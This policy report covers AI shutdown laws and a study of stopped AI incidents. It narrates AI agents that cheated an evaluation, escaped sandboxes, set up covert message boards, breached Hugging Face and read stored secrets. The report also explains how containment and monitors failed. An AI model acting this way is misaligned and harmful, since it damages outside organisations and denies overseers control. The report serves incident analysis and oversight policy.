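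The bill was introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917, according to the U.S. Congress' official record. On 6 August, its Democratic sponsor, Ted Lieu, called for Congress to pass it within the year (Ted Lieu's office, 2026). *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study from 4 October, reports that the bill had one cosponsor, the Republican Nathaniel Moran, and had gone to a House subcommittee but had not become law.

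### A breach that begins in a test

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill in light of OpenAI's admission that its models had hacked another company, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), a press report on the website of Lieu's office. But the bill may not cover that kind of breach. Its definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking abilities.

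The government could argue that the exclusion no longer applied once the agents had escaped. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and another company's servers are not part of one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a developer could reply that its agents were still taking part in the evaluation. If that were right, the developer would have no duty to report the breach, and the government could not order it to stop.

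The gap may be unintentional, since Lieu's text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role. Congress would have to change the wording to close it, because the bill lets the Secretary redefine by regulation which companies and technologies it covers, but not which incidents.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, takes a narrower approach. It requires developers to report, among other incidents, cases where a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law exempts only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", so the exemption would not cover a test of hacking skill in which an agent unexpectedly deceived its developer.

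The bill may also not cover unreleased models. It applies to companies that offer "such technology" to others and earn money from it, so a developer might argue that it doesn't apply to a model still in the laboratory.

### Reporting duties and powers to intervene

Many governments now want to hear about AI incidents, but fewer have given anyone the power to act on the report.

| Rules | Deadline for reporting | Who receives the report | Power to stop the AI |
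|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; five for serious cybersecurity breaches | The EU's AI Office | The European Commission can require the provider to withdraw a model |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an authority such as the police | None |
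| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, an authority such as the police | None |

Zhang and colleagues say the short deadlines can enable a rapid emergency response. A report within 24 hours could help, but Perez notes that neither state's law specifies what the recipient should do with the report or ensures that the recipient has the expertise or authority to intervene.

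The EU has stronger powers, but they mostly concern whether a product may be on the market. If a company ignores the Commission's request to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, the EU AI Act requires a stop button or similar procedure, which the people overseeing the system may use but public authorities may not. A company that uses such a system must also suspend it if it has reason to think the system poses a risk, even when it has followed the provider's instructions. However, the company may know too little about how the system works to judge the risk.

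Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop an AI system or be able to stop one. Some are narrow. For example, a separate California law requires developers to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has removed the model's ability to label its output as AI-generated. Among national laws, Vietnam's assigns responsibility most completely. After a serious incident, developers must repair, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can order a suspension when necessary. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life, but no single agency is in charge.

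Company policies have a similar gap. Perez examined four, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, and found that none requires the developer to build a way to interrupt a model. The policies on frontier models mainly describe when a company would delay development or withhold a release.

### Did anyone stop the AI in 1,213 incidents?

Perez also studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. After he removed cases in which AI played only an incidental part, 1,213 incidents remained. In 972 of them, or 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm.

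Of the 241 stops, 76 came from private companies that withdrew or suspended a system, 58 from government agencies, 41 from courts and 34 from platforms or cloud providers. Only 32 came from an automatic technical cutoff.

Perez judged that in 340 of the other 972 incidents, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the remaining 632, there was no usable way to stop it, which he attributed to a lack of legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and a lack of technology in 126. A typical example of the legal gap is COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. People documented its errors and racial bias for years, but no institution withdrew it.

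The pattern reverses for agents, which Perez defines to include self-driving cars and robots as well as software. Of the 35 agent incidents without a usable stop, 30 lacked the technology and five lacked the authority. For physical harm, 51 of 64 lacked the technology. A law like the AI Kill Switch Act would therefore need to do both things it proposes, because an order to stop an agent is of little use if nobody has built the means to carry it out.

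### How Perez coded the incidents

Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the incidents independently using written rules. He then resolved their disagreements with a fixed procedure and decided the hard cases himself.

The models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, and on whether a stop would have been feasible in 60%. Some agreement happens by chance, particularly when most incidents fall into one category. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

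κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Perez reports a kappa of 0.46 for what stopped the system, which implies that the models would have agreed on about 63% of incidents by chance. For feasibility, kappa was only 0.32. He also checked 24 difficult incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the classification of five, so two models can evidently make the same mistake.

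The 80% figure depends partly on what counts as a stop. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry, and the Tesla's driver was killed in an instant. Perez counts this as an incident without a stop, and would have done so even if Tesla had withdrawn Autopilot afterwards. The database also collects only reported incidents, so it probably misses many failures that someone stopped quietly, and the figure can't show how often people stop AI failures in general.

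The split between legal and technical gaps is even less certain. Perez has no measure of how well the two models would have agreed on it. His rules also treat deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem because victims lack a remedy that works across borders, although he accepts that software can't reliably screen out such content in advance. A reader who considers screening the main obstacle would call many of these cases technical. If 190 of the 506 legal cases changed category, the two groups would be equal at 316 each. The COMPAS case is also debatable. Wisconsin's highest court heard a challenge and allowed judges to keep using the software, so arguably a stop was available and the court chose not to use it.

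Perez's results are good evidence that legal authority is often missing, but the exact share deserves little weight. The finding about agents is more relevant to future AI, but it rests on only 35 incidents, and the models' judgments of autonomy were less consistent.

### The dispute over emergency powers

Many people worry that a government would abuse a power to shut down AI, for instance to punish a company it dislikes. The order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 lends some support to this worry. According to Perez, the government did not publish the order or its legal basis, and disclosed no specific national-security finding.

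Supporters of a shutdown law can reply that the government acted without one, by using export controls, and that a law could at least set limits. Perez proposes that each order give reasons, identify the activity to be stopped, set conditions for restarting, and expire after a short time unless officials show that it is still necessary. The AI Kill Switch Act meets this standard only in part. It provides for a report to Congress and court review, but sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for ending one.

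Officials could also order a shutdown by mistake. Under the bill, a company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and if they don't, the request is refused. The order stays in force throughout. If a shutdown cost customers £120 million a day, as in the earlier example of 10,000 companies, they could lose £600 million even if the appeal succeeded.

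Courts may not be able to repair this kind of damage. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the US government banned deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the ban because it treated every rig as equally dangerous, but the government replaced it with another that had the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

A badly handled shutdown can itself be dangerous. In July 2013, firefighters in Quebec put out a fire on a parked oil train and shut down its locomotive, following railway instructions. This cut the supply to the air brakes, and the crew had not set enough hand brakes to hold the train. The train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where the derailment and fire killed 47 people.

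These cases are reasons to design shutdown orders carefully, rather than to give no one the power to issue them. When US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes, they let aircraft already in the air land first. China had grounded the same model two days earlier. The US regulators acted before investigators had established the cause, because waiting would have meant more flights on an aircraft with a deadly design flaw. They lifted the order once they had specified the repairs each aircraft needed.

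The argument for relying on developers is that they know their systems best and can act fastest. But O'Brien and colleagues warn that companies withdrawing a model may lose money, reputation and customers, and may fall behind less careful competitors. They suggest industry standards, regulation or financial incentives to reduce these risks. A government order would also let managers tell customers and shareholders that they had no choice.

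Voluntary cooperation between companies has the same weakness. A group of security firms and internet companies worked together to contain the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008. One participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". An AI agent may rely on one company's model, another's servers and a third's payment system, and Perez found no law that requires such companies to help one another stop the agent.

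Even with legal authority to order a shutdown, the government would still depend on developers for information, since officials usually learn of a problem from the company that caused it. A company that is reluctant to shut down its model may be just as reluctant to report a problem that calls for a shutdown. California and Connecticut now forbid frontier developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a serious danger to the public, which gives officials another way to learn of problems.

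## What did the AI agent incidents of 2026 show about early and late action?

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. They let the agents continue after the first two. After the third, they stopped the work, made repairs and restarted within two days, but the agents soon found another way out. The incident is a good argument for acting early, but it also suggests that an early stop achieves little if staff repair one fault without asking why the agents were exploiting it.

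### Impossible tasks and a message board

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. An agent passes by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data hidden in the target system. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, the shared package service. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests, to measure the models' full ability.

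Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. When agents could not succeed honestly, they looked for ways to cheat, and they were more likely to try the longer they worked.

On 12 May, an agent that needed a file it couldn't access left a note in Artifactory, a service that stores software packages, asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the service into a message board. The agents picked up this habit in training, which OpenAI later discovered had sometimes rewarded them for cheating and for probing the computers around them.

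The easiest preventive step might have been to remove the unsolved tasks from the test. But a task that no model has solved may just be very hard, and developers need hard tasks to measure more capable models.

### 26 May: an odd observation

Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and found that agents had reached the internet without permission. On the same day, agents doing unrelated research used Hugging Face users' exposed credentials to set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence that the relay was connected with the July break-in, and doesn't say in its report whether the team knew about the relay.

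The notes would have looked more like a curiosity than the start of an attack to someone who knew only what the team saw. But OpenAI could have acted on them with fairly little disruption, by closing the route to the internet and stopping agents from seeing one another's files. This might have interrupted a training run for a few days.

Closing the message board and the internet route in May could have done more good than acting at any later date, because the research model that led the July attack was in training while they were open. During one of its training runs, the rate of serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Closing the routes in May might have kept the model from learning to do this, whereas stopping the model in July could only have interrupted behaviour it had already learned. The model might still have learned something similar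 from other faults in its training.

### 27 June: an alert and a decision to continue

On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a security tool alerted staff to a port sweep, in which a program tries one network connection after another to see which are open. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

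They knew much more than the team in May and had less to lose by stopping. They would have had to end one internal evaluation, which no customer depended on, and spend some time investigating. In August, OpenAI paused much of its training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face incident. If a three-day stop in June had a better than 3 in 14 chance (about 21%) of preventing that pause, it would have saved OpenAI time on average. The real threshold was probably lower, because the August pause covered far more work than one evaluation and this calculation leaves out the harm to Hugging Face.

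The staff on call could not know any of this, and they had to judge one alert among others. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts it received that summer or how many were harmless. The company concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Stopping the agents on 27 June would probably have prevented the outage they caused a week later. It might also have prevented the break-in, depending on what staff did before restarting them.

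### 5 to 7 July: a repair that did not last

Late on 4 July, the agents overloaded Artifactory, and it stopped working. Responders found an unauthorised account and programs that let the agents run commands on the service. They took Artifactory offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and built a fresh copy, which erased the message board. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, Artifactory's maker. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem.

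Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. The earliest run that outside investigators later examined began at about 21.00 UTC that day, and by 00.06 the next day agents were back on the internet. They had a new message board that afternoon.

OpenAI had closed the hole the agents had used, but the unsolved tasks were still in the test, the agents still shared one service, and the model still had its learned habit of looking for ways round its limits. The leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the message board existed or that communication between agents mattered, although the responders of 27 June had noted both the board and its use. This was a failure of escalation, because the company had the information but it had not reached the people who decided to restart.

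The case for a longer stop depends least on hindsight here. The agents had already taken over one of OpenAI's own services, so staff didn't have to foresee an attack on Hugging Face to have a reason to stop. One of the two models in the tests was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and the other was already on sale, so customers would hardly have noticed a delay of a week or two. If OpenAI had kept the cyber evaluations paused until it could explain the agents' behaviour, it would very probably have prevented the break-in.

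### 11 to 13 July: who stopped the attack?

The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had meant to isolate roughly 1,200 agents from one another, but they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

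The agents had worked out within hours how to produce correct flags. But they believed that the program scoring the test would check how they had obtained the flags, so they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents could have cheated without attacking anyone, so a risk assessment based on what they needed to do would have missed the attack.

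By OpenAI's count, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. At about 01.30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that an outside process ended the runs. Far fewer agents were still running early on 13 July, when they took the code. Activity had already fallen considerably when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents that day. Luck may therefore have limited the harm as much as either company's response did.

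Hugging Face detected the attack on its own. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company uses AI models to sort security alerts, and that several alerts taken together revealed the intrusion. The main attack began on a Saturday, and the agents spent more than two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, according to The Record. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its weekend coverage had been inadequate.

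When Hugging Face investigated the attack, it asked commercial AI models to analyse its records, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. It instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Open weights helped Hugging Face respond here, although they also make a misbehaving model harder to recall. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test an open-weight model they can run themselves before they need it.

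### 19 July: five and a half hours after the alert

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. It apparently did not know that its agents were responsible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026).

Fast action can be valuable even when a response starts more than a week late. At 12.03 on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual account activity in Artifactory. It was too late to protect Hugging Face, but the agents were also attacking OpenAI. At 14.43 they used stolen credentials to read 956 of the company's stored secrets (such as passwords and keys), including some belonging to the security tool. Responders began stopping the runs at 17.37. If they had started within two hours of the alert, they would probably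 have kept those secrets safe.

It took another ten days to find everything. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, staff reported that all work involving the research model's family had been shut down and that they had locked its weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. But on 29 July it found one more saved version from the same family still running, with little traffic, and shut it down.

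These steps were much less disruptive than withdrawing a public product, because only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the research model. The leftover version is more troubling, because OpenAI still did not have a complete list of what was running after it had locked the weights and stopped the known work.

### Would OpenAI's newer monitoring have stopped it?

OpenAI replayed the July records and claims that its newer monitors would have raised the alarm more than 30 hours before the breach. That fits best with an alert on 9 July. Agents had been on the internet since the start of 8 July, and by 08.30 on 9 July they were also running commands on a system set up by a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company. The alert might therefore have protected Hugging Face but come too late for Modal's customer.

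An alert also has to lead to a stop. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, staff decided that a stop was unnecessary. OpenAI's newer 30-minute rule, under which staff pause when they are unsure, addresses that problem more directly than a better monitor would.

### The hundredfold reduction

OpenAI also claims that the safeguards in its products can make models less likely to attack surrounding computer systems. After the incident, it built a test of how often models do this while taking ExploitGym, and found that the tendency "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions. OpenAI describes the similar experiments with its coding agent, Codex, as preliminary. The drop may also have been smaller in some tests, since OpenAI says only that it "can" be that large.

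Even a hundredfold drop may not be enough when a developer runs agents in very large numbers. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI launched tens of thousands. If it launched 30,000, the 1,200 that used the message board were 4% of the total:

Without the safeguards: 30,000 × 4% = 1,200 agents

With a hundredfold reduction: 30,000 × 0.04% = 12 agents

Twelve agents could not have divided up the work the way 700 did, and fewer of them would have found one another. But one agent started the main message board, and another found both the exposed Hugging Face credentials and the first way to extract data. The safeguards would have made the attack much less likely, but not impossible.

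The filters were off because a developer can't measure a model's full hacking ability while filters block its attacks. But instructions to stay within the permitted system need not weaken an attack on the assigned target, so OpenAI could keep those instructions in place during most tests.

No independent party has checked either claim. Wijk and colleagues did not review OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident, although they think the missing filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Ryan Greenblatt and the two METR researchers are among those who doubt that better security controls alone will prevent a repeat, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

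### How independent was the review?

OpenAI set the dates that Wijk and colleagues could investigate and could redact non-public information. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they value at about $400,000. They report no important redactions beyond those they mark. They say they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which made errors. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

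A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called OpenAI's terms too restrictive and asked for the kind of access that US transport-accident investigators have. METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. With that access, they could test the hundredfold claim themselves and find out how often similar behaviour had appeared in training.

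### The August pause

Sam Altman said on 28 July that the attack had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). In August, the company said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI then resumed smaller runs but kept its largest planned run on hold while it collected more evidence that its safeguards worked.

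OpenAI used the time to repair its research systems. It put high-risk agents behind two independent layers of network controls, so that one fault would no longer open a route to the internet. It began building tools to stop every evaluation of a given type at once, and started writing down which behaviour must trigger an alarm and who may pause or restart the work. Some of the repairs also helped other companies. Willison (2026) notes that JFrog's update to Artifactory listed eight security flaws that JFrog credited OpenAI with finding.

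After the incident, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The $100 million is not a measure of the damage. The Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena, and members of Congress cited the incident when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

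### The September escape and the 11-day pause

Despite the repairs, a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet again in September, and OpenAI paused the training and internal use of its most capable models.

Reports disagree about when the model escaped. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September. But The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, which would have begun on 20 September. If the model escaped on the 2nd, OpenAI waited 18 days before pausing, which is hard to reconcile with its account of stopping the model within hours. The 20th is therefore much more likely, and the earlier date may be a misprint.

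In July, more than 11 days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. By September, detection had improved so much that the alert came within 15 minutes. No breach on the scale of July's followed, though OpenAI still gave up 11 days of training.

The September pause lasted longer than fixing a single setting would have taken. OpenAI used it to let teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped sandboxes, reached the live internet and communicated with agents they should not have been able to contact. OpenAI says they found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors. OpenAI had skipped this search for causes in early July, and it uncovered several problems that would otherwise have remained when training resumed.

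The search was incomplete. METR and Redwood Research separately found gaps, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times.

OpenAI also reviewed its records and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of this activity may have been trivial, such as a failed attempt to log in. But given how many organisations were notified, the Hugging Face break-in seems to have been the most serious case of a fairly common kind of misbehaviour, most of it unknown to the public.

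### The same failure at other developers

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real-world systems during pre-release tests. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Anthropic announced this on 30 July, two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed its own incident.

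Anthropic responded much as OpenAI did. In August 2026, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Wijk and colleagues note that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving agents from companies other than OpenAI, and cite a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber tests. The July attack should therefore not be blamed on one careless company or one unusual model. In the cases at OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer relied on a test environment to contain an agent trained to find weaknesses, and an error in the environment let it out. Checking the environment before each test would have been a preventive measure, and far less disruptive than suspending training for several weeks.

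### The stops nobody hears about

The published incidents are a biased sample. A developer has to explain itself when its agents break into another company, but nobody makes it announce that an engineer ended a suspicious run on a Tuesday afternoon. To learn whether stopping early is worthwhile, one would need to know how often each of four things happens:

| | A serious failure followed | No serious failure followed |
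|---|---|---|
| Staff stopped the activity | Sometimes published, as with the stop of 5 July | Averted failures and needless stops, rarely published |
| Staff let it continue | Usually published if it harms outsiders, as with the alert of 27 June | Harmless alerts, almost never published |

Suppose a developer gets 50 alerts like the one of 27 June in a year, and three of them concern agents that would break into another company if left running. Staff stop 40 runs, including two of the dangerous ones, and let the other ten continue. Outsiders hear only about the one break-in that happened and conclude that the company ignores warnings, although its staff prevented two others. They also never learn that 38 of the 40 stops were unnecessary, so they underestimate how often caution interrupts harmless work.

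Stopping a run also prevents anyone from seeing what the agents would have done. If OpenAI had ended the evaluation on 27 June, its staff might have recorded an odd case of agents sharing notes, and nobody could have shown that ending it had prevented an attack on Hugging Face.

A few near misses do become public. IT Brief New Zealand describes an internal OpenAI model that found many stuck programs and issued a command to end every program it had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out before it ran. OpenAI published this and other small incidents after it had resumed limited internal use of the model. If developers regularly reported such cases, along with the number of alerts and stops involved, outsiders could estimate how often early action prevents a failure and how often it only interrupts harmless work.

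## When is prevention cheaper than response in theory?

In theory, prevention is worth paying for whenever it costs less than the expected loss it removes. Whether it is also cheaper than response depends mainly on how much of the harm a response could still avert. Response alone can be the better choice if it would avert most of the harm, but only prevention helps if the harm is permanent by the time anyone reacts.

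### Lowering the chance of a loss or its size

In *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972), the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished two ways to reduce a risk without buying insurance. "Self-protection" lowers the probability of a loss, as a burglar alarm does, and "self-insurance" lowers its size, as a safe does by limiting what a burglar can take. Preventing AI failures is self-protection, and preparing to respond to them is mostly self-insurance.

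A hypothetical developer faces a 5% chance of a failure that would cost $10 billion. Prevention would cost $100 million and cut the probability to 2%. Preparing a response would cost $50 million and cut the loss by 60%, to $4 billion.

| What the developer buys | Spending | Expected loss | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | 5% × $10bn = $500m | $500m |
| Prevention alone | $100m | 2% × $10bn = $200m | $300m |
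| Response alone | $50m | 5% × $4bn = $200m | $250m |
| Both | $150m | 2% × $4bn = $80m | $230m |

Prevention and response each remove $300 million of expected loss on their own, so the cheaper one, response, is the better choice if only one is bought. Buying both is better still, since adding prevention to response costs $100 million and removes another $120 million of expected loss.

That margin is thin. If prevention cost $130 million, a developer that already had the response would see its total rise from $250 million to $260 million. A developer with no response would still save money, because its total would fall from $500 million to $330 million. Having the response reduces the value of prevention from $300 million to $120 million.

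In general, if *p* is the probability of the failure, *L* the loss, *a* the share of the probability that prevention removes and *b* the share of the loss that a response saves:

Value of prevention = *a* × (1 − *b*) × *p* × *L*

In the example this is 0.6 × 0.4 × $500 million = $120 million. The better either measure works, the less the other is worth. Adding up what each measure would save on its own gives $600 million, which is more than the developer stood to lose.

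### How much of the loss must a response save?

The 60% was an assumption, and the best choice changes if it is wrong:

| Share of the loss that a response saves | Prevention alone | Response alone | Both | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $300m | $550m | $350m | Prevention alone |
| 40% | $300m | $350m | $270m | Both |
| 60% | $300m | $250m | $230m | Both |
| 90% | $300m | $100m | $170m | Response alone |

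At these prices, the developer should buy only prevention if a response would save less than 25% of the loss, both prevention and response if it would save between 25% and 67%, and only response if it would save more than 67%.

The totals also don't show a difference in risk. Prevention alone and response alone both leave an expected loss of $200 million, but prevention leaves a 2% chance of losing $10 billion, while response leaves a 5% chance of losing $4 billion. A company worth $5 billion would survive the $4 billion loss but not the $10 billion one, so it might prefer response even if both cost the same. A hospital whose patients could die in any failure would probably care more about how often failures happen.

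### When more protection stops being worthwhile

Most safety budgets can grow or shrink by small amounts, and the first dollars usually do the most good. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Gordon and Loeb's 2002 result from information security. Under broad assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach, the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss.

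A simple case shows where the number comes from. Let *E* be the expected loss without protection and *z* the amount spent, and let each extra dollar remove the same small fraction, *k*, of whatever risk remains. The total cost is then:

*z* + *E* × e^(−*kz*)

The developer should stop spending on protection when one more dollar removes only one dollar of expected loss. This gives *z* = ln(*kE*) ÷ *k*. As a share of the expected loss, that is ln(*kE*) ÷ (*kE*), which is never more than 1/e, or about 37%. The share is small when protection works badly, because not much of it is worth buying, and also when it works very well, because a little is enough.

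For an expected loss of $500 million, the ceiling would be $184 million, a little above the $150 million that the developer spends on both measures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that organisations apply this limit to their whole budget for controlling agents. The limit makes sense for reviewers and alerts, which organisations can add one at a time, but not for a measure that can't be bought in parts. A new test network costing $250 million would exceed the limit, but if it cut the probability of failure from 5% to 2% and the developer had no response measures, it would still save a net $50 million.

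### What a day's delay costs

A later response prevents less harm, and how much less depends on how the harm grows. If the harm starts at one unit and doubles every day, it reaches 2 units after one day and 256 after eight. If the response comes after eight days instead of one, 128 times as much harm has already occurred.

The late response may still be worth having if the harm would have gone on growing. Say the failure would burn itself out after ten days, at 1,024 units:

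| Day on which the response stops the harm | Harm already done | Share of the total saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 99.8% |
| 5 | 32 | 97% |
| 8 | 256 | 75% |
| 9 | 512 | 50% |
| 9.5 | 724 | 29% |

When harm doubles every day, half of the total arrives on the last day. In the $10 billion example, a response saves more than 67% of the total before about day 8.4 and less than 25% after about day 9.6. A delay of 28 hours can therefore change the cheapest choice from response alone to prevention alone. If the harm had grown at a steady rate, the same delay would have allowed only about 12% of the total harm.

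The time harm takes to double matters more than the delay in responding. Under OpenAI's monitoring limits, up to 90 minutes could pass between the start of a failure and a pause. In that time, harm that doubles daily grows by about 4%, while harm that doubles every ten minutes, as it might if a program were copying itself between computers, grows 512-fold.

The harm from a failure rarely keeps doubling for long, because the failure runs out of targets or someone intervenes. But the developer has to choose its budget before it knows where the growth will end. Fast growth can also justify spending on faster response. If a faster monitor brings the response forward from day 9 to day 5, it nearly doubles the share of harm avoided and may cost less than lowering the probability of failure.

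### Harm that nobody can undo

Some harms, such as deaths or the publication of a model's weights, can't be reversed the way a bank payment can. If half of the $10 billion loss were immediately irreversible and a response saved 60% of the rest, it would save only 30% of the total. Response alone would then cost $400 million, compared with $300 million for prevention alone.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this reasoning to the most extreme catastrophes in *Existential Risks* (2002). He calls a catastrophe endurable if people can recover from it and terminal if they cannot. He defines an existential risk as a threat that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy most of humanity's potential, so even a world war might count as endurable.

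People have mostly learned to manage danger by trial and error. After an earthquake they build stronger houses, and after a nuclear accident they redesign reactors. Bostrom argues that this cannot work for existential risks, because nobody would be able to use the lesson. Governments would have to foresee the threat and bear the cost of preventing it before it happened.

People trying to prevent disasters would sometimes pay to prevent one that was never possible. Before the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, some people feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it couldn't have. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk at the time, because people can only act on the best estimate they have.

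Bostrom's argument is convincing about the final catastrophe but applies less to the failures that might come before it. He notes that smaller asteroid impacts help scientists estimate the danger of a large one, although he thinks most of the gravest risks have no such precedent. For AI, incidents like the July break-in at Hugging Face may provide one, if a catastrophe would begin in a similar way. Monitoring and emergency shutdown can also still help, even if Bostrom is right, as long as they stop a small failure before it becomes terminal.

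It also doesn't show that any particular preventive measure works. Spending $100 million on a test that leaves the probability of failure unchanged at 5% is a waste, however terrible the failure would be.

### When someone else bears the loss

So far the comparison has included every cost, whoever pays it, but a developer will count only its own. If the company in the example has $2 billion, it can't pay more than that for a $10 billion failure. Prevention would cut its expected payment from $100 million to $40 million, so it would spend $100 million to save $60 million. It has even less reason to prepare a response. Reducing the damage from $10 billion to $4 billion would save it nothing, because either amount would bankrupt it.

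If the company considered only its own money, it would buy neither measure, and the total expected cost would be $500 million instead of $230 million. Prevention alone would save money for a company with more than about $3.3 billion, and readiness alone would do so for one with more than $5 billion. In practice, a smaller company might be more careful than this because it fears losing customers.

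Lawyers call someone who cannot pay for the harm they cause "judgment-proof". The problem is central to the choice between liability, which makes people pay for harm afterwards, and regulation, which tells them beforehand what precautions to take. Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School identified four factors that determine which works better in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, a 1983 working paper published the following year:

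- Companies often know more about their own risks than officials do, which favours liability.
- Some cannot pay for all the harm they might cause, which favours regulation.
- Some would never face a lawsuit, perhaps because victims cannot trace the harm, which also favours regulation.
- Courts usually have work to do only after an accident, while inspectors need paying every year, which favours liability.

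Shavell set out the mathematics in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). If a company spends *x* on care, the probability of an accident is *p*(*x*) and the harm is *h*. Society wants the lowest total of *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*. But a company with assets *y* and a probability *q* of being sued will minimise:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × (*h* or *y*, whichever is smaller)

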